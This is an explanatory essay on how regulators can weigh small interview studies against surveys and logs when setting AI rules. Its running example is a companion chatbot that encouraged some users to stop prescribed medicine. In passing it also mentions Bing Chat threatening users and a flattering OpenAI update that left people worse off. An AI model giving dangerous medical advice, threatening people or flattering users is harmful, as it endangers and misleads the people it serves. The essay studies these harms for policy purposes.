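| Harmed users were ten times as likely to volunteer | 2%, by about 39,000 to 1 | 3% |
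| The researchers filled a quota of six | Neither | Any |

If harmed users were ten times as likely as other users to volunteer, the same six reports would be strong evidence for the lower rate, because at a true rate of 20%, about 17 of the 24 participants would have been harmed users.

Suppose the paper describes its sample as random, but the regulator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the researchers filled a quota. That small doubt lowers the ratio from 26,000 to about 2.4, because a quota would explain the six reports equally well at either rate. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of any enormous ratio from a small study, and spend its time on the paper's recruitment section.

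The interviews still show that the harm exists, if the regulator believes the reports. To judge that, the regulator has to ask how likely such reports would be if the app had never encouraged anyone to stop their medication. Some participants might have misremembered, or taken a suggestion to ask a doctor about a lower dose as encouragement to stop. A genuine saved conversation from one participant would nearly settle the question. Without any records, reports from six people who had all read the same viral post about the app should count for less than reports from six who had never heard of the problem.

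### A calculation that combined interviews with numbers

Medical researchers have tried to combine interviews and statistics in a single calculation. For example, *Factors affecting uptake of childhood immunisation* (Roberts, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2002) combined 11 qualitative and 32 quantitative studies of what affects vaccination in developed countries, at a time when fewer British children were getting the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella.

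They used the qualitative studies to identify factors that might matter and to form a prior, the probabilities a researcher assigns before looking at the numerical data. They then updated the prior with the quantitative studies. They concluded that researchers who used only one kind of study might miss relevant factors or misjudge their importance, which could lead to bad policy. They wanted to find out whether such a calculation was feasible and useful, and they thought the method needed more development.

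An invented case shows how the arithmetic works. A company interviews people who have stopped using its chatbot, and comes to believe that about 40% of them left over privacy. It decides that this belief deserves as much weight as ten survey responses, four naming privacy and six not. It then surveys 20 other people who left, and two name privacy. The combined estimate is

(4 + 2)/(10 + 20) = 20%

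If the company had surveyed 2,000 people and 200 had named privacy, the estimate would be about 10%, and the interviews would hardly change it. If it had kept the small survey but treated the interviews as worth 100 responses, the estimate would have fallen only to 35%.

No formula determines whether to use ten or 100. This problem arose in a later worked example by van Grootel, in *Using Bayesian information for matching qualitative and quantitative sources*. The qualitative and quantitative studies gave different answers, and the prior considerably influenced the result. Van Grootel tested how the result changed when the prior was more or less precise, and anyone who uses the method should publish a similar test.

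Qualitative researchers can fairly object that the method lets interviews shape only the starting assumptions, which a large enough survey then outweighs. The company's calculation also leaves out what exactly people feared about privacy, which is what its engineers most need to know. And a figure like 20% can make the company look better informed than it is.

Defenders of numerical weights can reply that anyone who reads some interviews and then a survey gives each some weight, and that writing the weights down lets other people object. That's a good argument for writing them down, though not for treating them as precise. For most AI norms, a full calculation is probably more work than it's worth, but a regulator could usefully ask its staff how many survey responses they think a set of interviews is worth, and why.

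Roberts and colleagues' point about missing factors applies even if nobody does the arithmetic. A survey can't correct a wrong belief about a factor that nobody thought to ask about.

### What a mistake would cost

Watson and Lilford (2016), in *Integrating multiple sources of evidence*, point out that every choice in health policy has a downside, including the choice to do nothing. The same is true of AI norms, so a regulator that ignores a study because it is small is still making a choice with a downside.

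How sure the regulator needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C be the cost of making a rule when the claim is false, and B the cost of not making it when the claim is true. If p is the probability that the claim is true, making the rule is the better bet when

p > C/(C + B)

If missing a real harm would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary rule, the regulator should act once it thinks the claim is 10% likely. It should wait until it is 75% sure if the unnecessary rule would be three times as bad as missing the harm. The regulator usually has to guess these ratios, but a rough guess is enough to show that demanding near-certainty makes little sense for a rule that imposes little burden.

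A mistaken rule does less harm if the regulator can easily reverse it. Watson and Lilford describe how Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s, investigated why so many women in one maternity division died of childbed fever. After a colleague cut his finger during an autopsy and died of a similar disease, Semmelweis inferred that material from corpses was the cause. He had medical students disinfect their hands after autopsies, and deaths fell sharply. One death was weak evidence for a general theory, but disinfecting hands took little effort, the hospital could have stopped at any time, and trying it also tested the theory.

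Reversing a rule does not always undo the harm it caused. If a company removes an AI companion that thousands of people talk to every night, restoring it six months later will not undo the distress of those who lost it.

The regulator or company also has to consider whether better evidence could arrive in time. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a new feature seriously harms 200 users a month, and a trial would take three months. If it leaves the feature on for everybody until it has an answer, the expected number of people harmed is 0.5 × 200 × 3, or 300. If it switches the feature off for a random half of users, the expected number falls to 150, and it can run the trial by comparing the two halves. Some studies aren't worth waiting for because no plausible result would change the decision, as when a company would add a one-line warning whatever a survey found.

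### Whether the cost of error should affect what counts as established

Philosophers call a more general version of this reasoning the argument from inductive risk. Grote and Buchholz's *Shaking up the dogma* describes it as the view that the decision to accept or reject a hypothesis should depend partly on how much harm it would do society to accept it when it is false or reject it when it is true. The paper traces the argument to Rudner in 1953, and to later work by Douglas and Steel. The argument opposes the ideal of a science free of moral and social values.

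A regulator may conclude from the evidence that a claim is 30% likely, but more interviews can't show whether 30% is enough to justify a rule. That depends on how bad it would be to make the rule if the claim is false, or not to make it if the claim is true.

Researchers can report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a claim, and leave the decision to someone with the authority to make it, but this solves only part of the problem. A regulator's fear of an unnecessary ban shouldn't change the likelihood ratio, but researchers make consequential choices before anyone can calculate a probability. Varadarajan and colleagues, for example, had to decide which chatbot behaviours to class as facilitating harm, and a researcher who worries more about overlooking victims will tend to choose a broader definition. Biddle and Kukla, whose work Grote and Buchholz discuss, extended the argument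 to choices of this kind.

Grote and Buchholz accept that machine-learning models are not free of values, but argue that some apparent trade-offs are not real. They count a trade-off as real only if the two aims can't both be met and choosing between them is hard. They think developers can sometimes avoid choosing between an accurate model and an interpretable one by specifying exactly what the model is for.

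It is sometimes possible to act quickly and learn more at the same time. A company that switches a risky feature off for half its users gets some protection and some evidence, so it may not need to settle how much delay is acceptable. But nobody can run a randomised trial of a rare catastrophe, and a legislature can't easily ban something for only half its citizens.

The argument from inductive risk is also open to abuse. An official who wants a ban can treat six interviews as proof and defend this by saying the stakes are high. High stakes are a reason to act on weaker evidence, but they don't make the evidence stronger. If the official has to state the probability and the stakes separately, other people can see which one the case for a ban depends on.

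### Do high standards of evidence delay needed rules?

In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that holding rules to too high a standard can make the evidence itself harder to get. (Bommasani and a slightly larger group returned to the subject in *Science* later in 2025, in an article that *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites.)

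Casper and colleagues begin by arguing that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others, and the AI research community is not representative of the people its products affect. A policy of acting only on strong evidence would therefore neglect some harms much more than others.

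Small studies are often the first evidence of a harm that is hard to measure or that falls on people whom researchers rarely meet. A regulator that ignored all evidence below the standard of a national survey or a trial would learn about such harms late.

Casper and colleagues also argue from history. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests called for more research to put off regulation, and they quote a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regard demands for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay". These examples show that people can abuse such demands, but in all of them the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would also include scares that faded, where waiting for evidence prevented a useless rule, and Casper and colleagues don't attempt one.

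Their proposed solution is more persuasive than the history. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports on how people use a system after its release. By their count in February 2025, only one of seven jurisdictions, the European Union, had a rule in force requiring developers to report substantial incidents.

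The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The sentence that Casper and colleagues quote from Bommasani's group concerns only highly committal policy, and they acknowledge that the same article calls for incident reporting and monitoring. They object that it gives regulators no particular role in these, and that its milestones are too vague to tell when researchers have met them. Without clear milestones, a regulator who must wait for more evidence could wait indefinitely.

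They also object that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. The article later added a general note that several authors had other affiliations, without naming them. Readers were entitled to know about the ties, but an argument for strong evidence isn't wrong just because someone with a financial interest makes it.

Casper and colleagues, however, dismiss the downsides of registration and reporting rules too quickly. They consider requiring developers to register a system with the government if it costs more than a certain amount to build, and call the downside practically negligible. That is plausible for a handful of very large companies, but much less plausible for a reporting duty on every school or clinic that uses a chatbot. They also answer the worry that reports will lead to harsher rules by pointing out that policymakers would then be acting on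 evidence. This is mostly right, but incident reports can mislead policymakers about how often a problem occurs, because four hundred reports sound alarming whether the product has ten thousand users or a hundred million.

When interviews from a small study are the only evidence that a harm exists, they are often a good enough reason to make companies look for it, although this use doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

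### A procedure for weighing a study

A rule-writer can put these considerations in order:

1. **Name the claim.** Write it as a full sentence, such as "the app has encouraged some users to stop taking prescribed medicine". If the rule depends on several claims, write each one down.
2. **Ask how the researchers found the participants.** Then ask whether the same result would have appeared if the claim were false. If it would, the study deserves no weight for that claim.
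3. **Look for independent studies.** Three separate studies with a likelihood ratio of 5 each give a combined ratio of 125. If all three interviewed the same people about the same events, the ratio may still be close to 5.
4. **Choose the strength of the rule.** Pick the mildest rule that would deal with the problem, and check whether the probability of the claim is high enough given the cost of each mistake.
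5. **Set a date for review.** State in advance what evidence would lead to a stronger rule, a weaker one or none.

In the second step, the regulator can estimate a study's bias and correct for it, which Watson and Lilford recommend over discarding the study or taking it at face value. They describe a method, developed by Turner and colleagues, in which several reviewers independently judge how large an effect bias alone could have produced. For the companion app, reviewers might estimate how much more likely harmed users were to volunteer than other users. If their answers ranged from twice to ten times as likely, the rate of harm that best fits six reports in 24 would range from 14% down to 3%. A regulator could honestly publish that range, stating that it rests on reviewers' opinions.

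In the third step, studies with different participants aren't necessarily independent. If two teams recruit from the same forum, their samples will share any bias the forum has, even if nobody takes part in both studies.

A company can misuse the first step by naming a claim that nobody made. If a regulator asks whether the app ever encourages people to stop taking medicine, the company might reply that the study doesn't show how many users this affects, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

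The fifth step is the easiest to neglect. Officials rarely get into trouble for leaving a harmless-looking rule in place, so a provisional rule without a date tends to become permanent.

### A warning label, a reporting duty and a ban

Suppose the regulator has only the study of 24 companion-app users as evidence, and two of the six who reported harm have shared saved conversations that confirm what they said. The regulator is considering three rules.

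The mildest measure is a label in the app warning that its statements about medicines may be wrong and that users should ask a doctor or pharmacist before changing a dose. The label is justified if the app sometimes gives this dangerous advice, and the saved conversations show that it does. The regulator has no reason to wait for a survey, because the label costs little and can be withdrawn.

The label will help only if users notice it, understand it and act on it. Watson and Lilford recommend estimating each step in such a chain separately when nobody has measured the final outcome. Their example is electronic prescribing systems in hospitals, where a review found 16 studies of medication errors, six of harm from drugs and none that directly measured patient outcomes. Ten interviews might be enough to show that people misread the label. If they understand it, the company could show two versions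 to random groups of users and compare how many then ask the app about changing a dose. The regulator might set the review for six months later and drop the label if neither version makes any difference.

A reporting duty would require the company to search its conversations for this kind of advice and report what it finds. It rests on two claims, that the harm exists and that nobody knows how common it is, and the interviews support both. Casper and colleagues' argument works best for this type of rule.

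The duty has to cover searching for cases as well as reporting them. Casper and colleagues note that common legal advice warns companies against writing down dangers, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that only had to report the cases it knew about would have a reason not to look. The interviews can help the regulator define what to look for, because the saved conversations show how the app phrases such advice. The regulator should also require the total number of users and conversations, which it needs to work out a rate. The main drawbacks are the staff time and loss of privacy involved in checking flagged conversations. After a year, the regulator could review whether the numbers justify these drawbacks.

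The third rule would ban companion apps from discussing medicines at all, even to remind people to take their pills or explain a side effect. To justify it, the regulator needs to know roughly how many people the advice harms, how many the other conversations help, and whether a narrower fix would work. Twenty-four interviews are poor evidence on all three.

Suppose the regulator thinks the ban would do more good than harm if the rate is 20% but not if it is 2%, and that an unnecessary ban would be twice as bad as a missing one. It then needs to be 67% sure of the higher rate to justify the ban. If it started at 10% and saw a one-in-ten chance of a hidden quota, the interviews would have a likelihood ratio of 2.4 and would raise its probability to 21%. If it were certain that the sample was random, the same interviews would raise it above 99.9%. The case for the ban would therefore depend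 almost entirely on how far the regulator trusts one paragraph about recruitment, which is a bad basis for a permanent rule.

The regulator still has reason to act. If the app has a million users, even 2% is 20,000 people, and some of them may take medicine that they can't safely stop. Both rates are too high to let the app keep giving this advice. The regulator could order the company to stop it, and could suspend all discussion of medicines in the app for three months while the company shows that its fix works. A suspension that ends automatically needs much less evidence than a ban, provided the regulator doesn't keep renewing it without reviewing new evidence.

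### When interviews conflict with surveys or logs

Some conflicts between sources disappear when the rule-writer checks what each one measured. For example, the usage data on emotional reliance on chatbots counted messages, not people. A survey about the past month and interviews about the past three years can also give different results and both be right.

If the two sources address the same claim but disagree, it usually makes more sense to ask how each could be wrong than to average them. Suppose the interviews suggest that a quarter of users have received dangerous advice about medicines, while the company's software finds such advice in the conversations of 0.1% of users. The average is about 12.5%, which neither source supports. The interviews may have attracted people with bad experiences, and the software may have missed advice that the app phrased indirectly.

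The company can test the second possibility on the interviewees' conversations, if they consent. Someone first reads the conversations of the six people who reported harm to confirm what the app wrote, and the company then runs its software on them. If the software misses five of the six, the 0.1% figure is probably far too low, and the company should improve the search before relying on any number. Six conversations are too few to calculate a corrected rate. If the software catches all six, it probably catches most advice of this kind, since software that caught only 60% would catch all six less than 5% of the time. The low rate would then be fairly credible, and recruitment would probably explain the high one.

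Interviews can also test what the company infers from its logs. The company can invite a random selection of users whose conversations the software flagged and ask them what happened next. Some may have ignored the advice, and some may have been writing a story in which a character stops taking medicine. Ten such interviews could show that the number of flagged conversations doesn't measure harm.

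A rule-writer who relies on a survey should find out whether respondents understood the question. If 90% of a chatbot's users say in a survey that they know how to delete their conversations, but most of 15 interviewees can't do it when asked to, the survey probably measured users' confidence rather than their ability. Fifteen people are too few to produce a better figure than the 90%, but they give the company a good reason to run a larger test in which people have to delete a conversation.

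If the sources still conflict when a decision is due, a regulator or company should give more weight to records on what the software did, to a well-run survey on how many people hold a view, and to interviews on how an experience felt. OpenAI's trial data and its testers' concerns about the flattering update could both have been accurate, because people can like a chatbot that leaves them worse off. A company in that position could delay the release for a week and ask the testers to show which replies bothered them.
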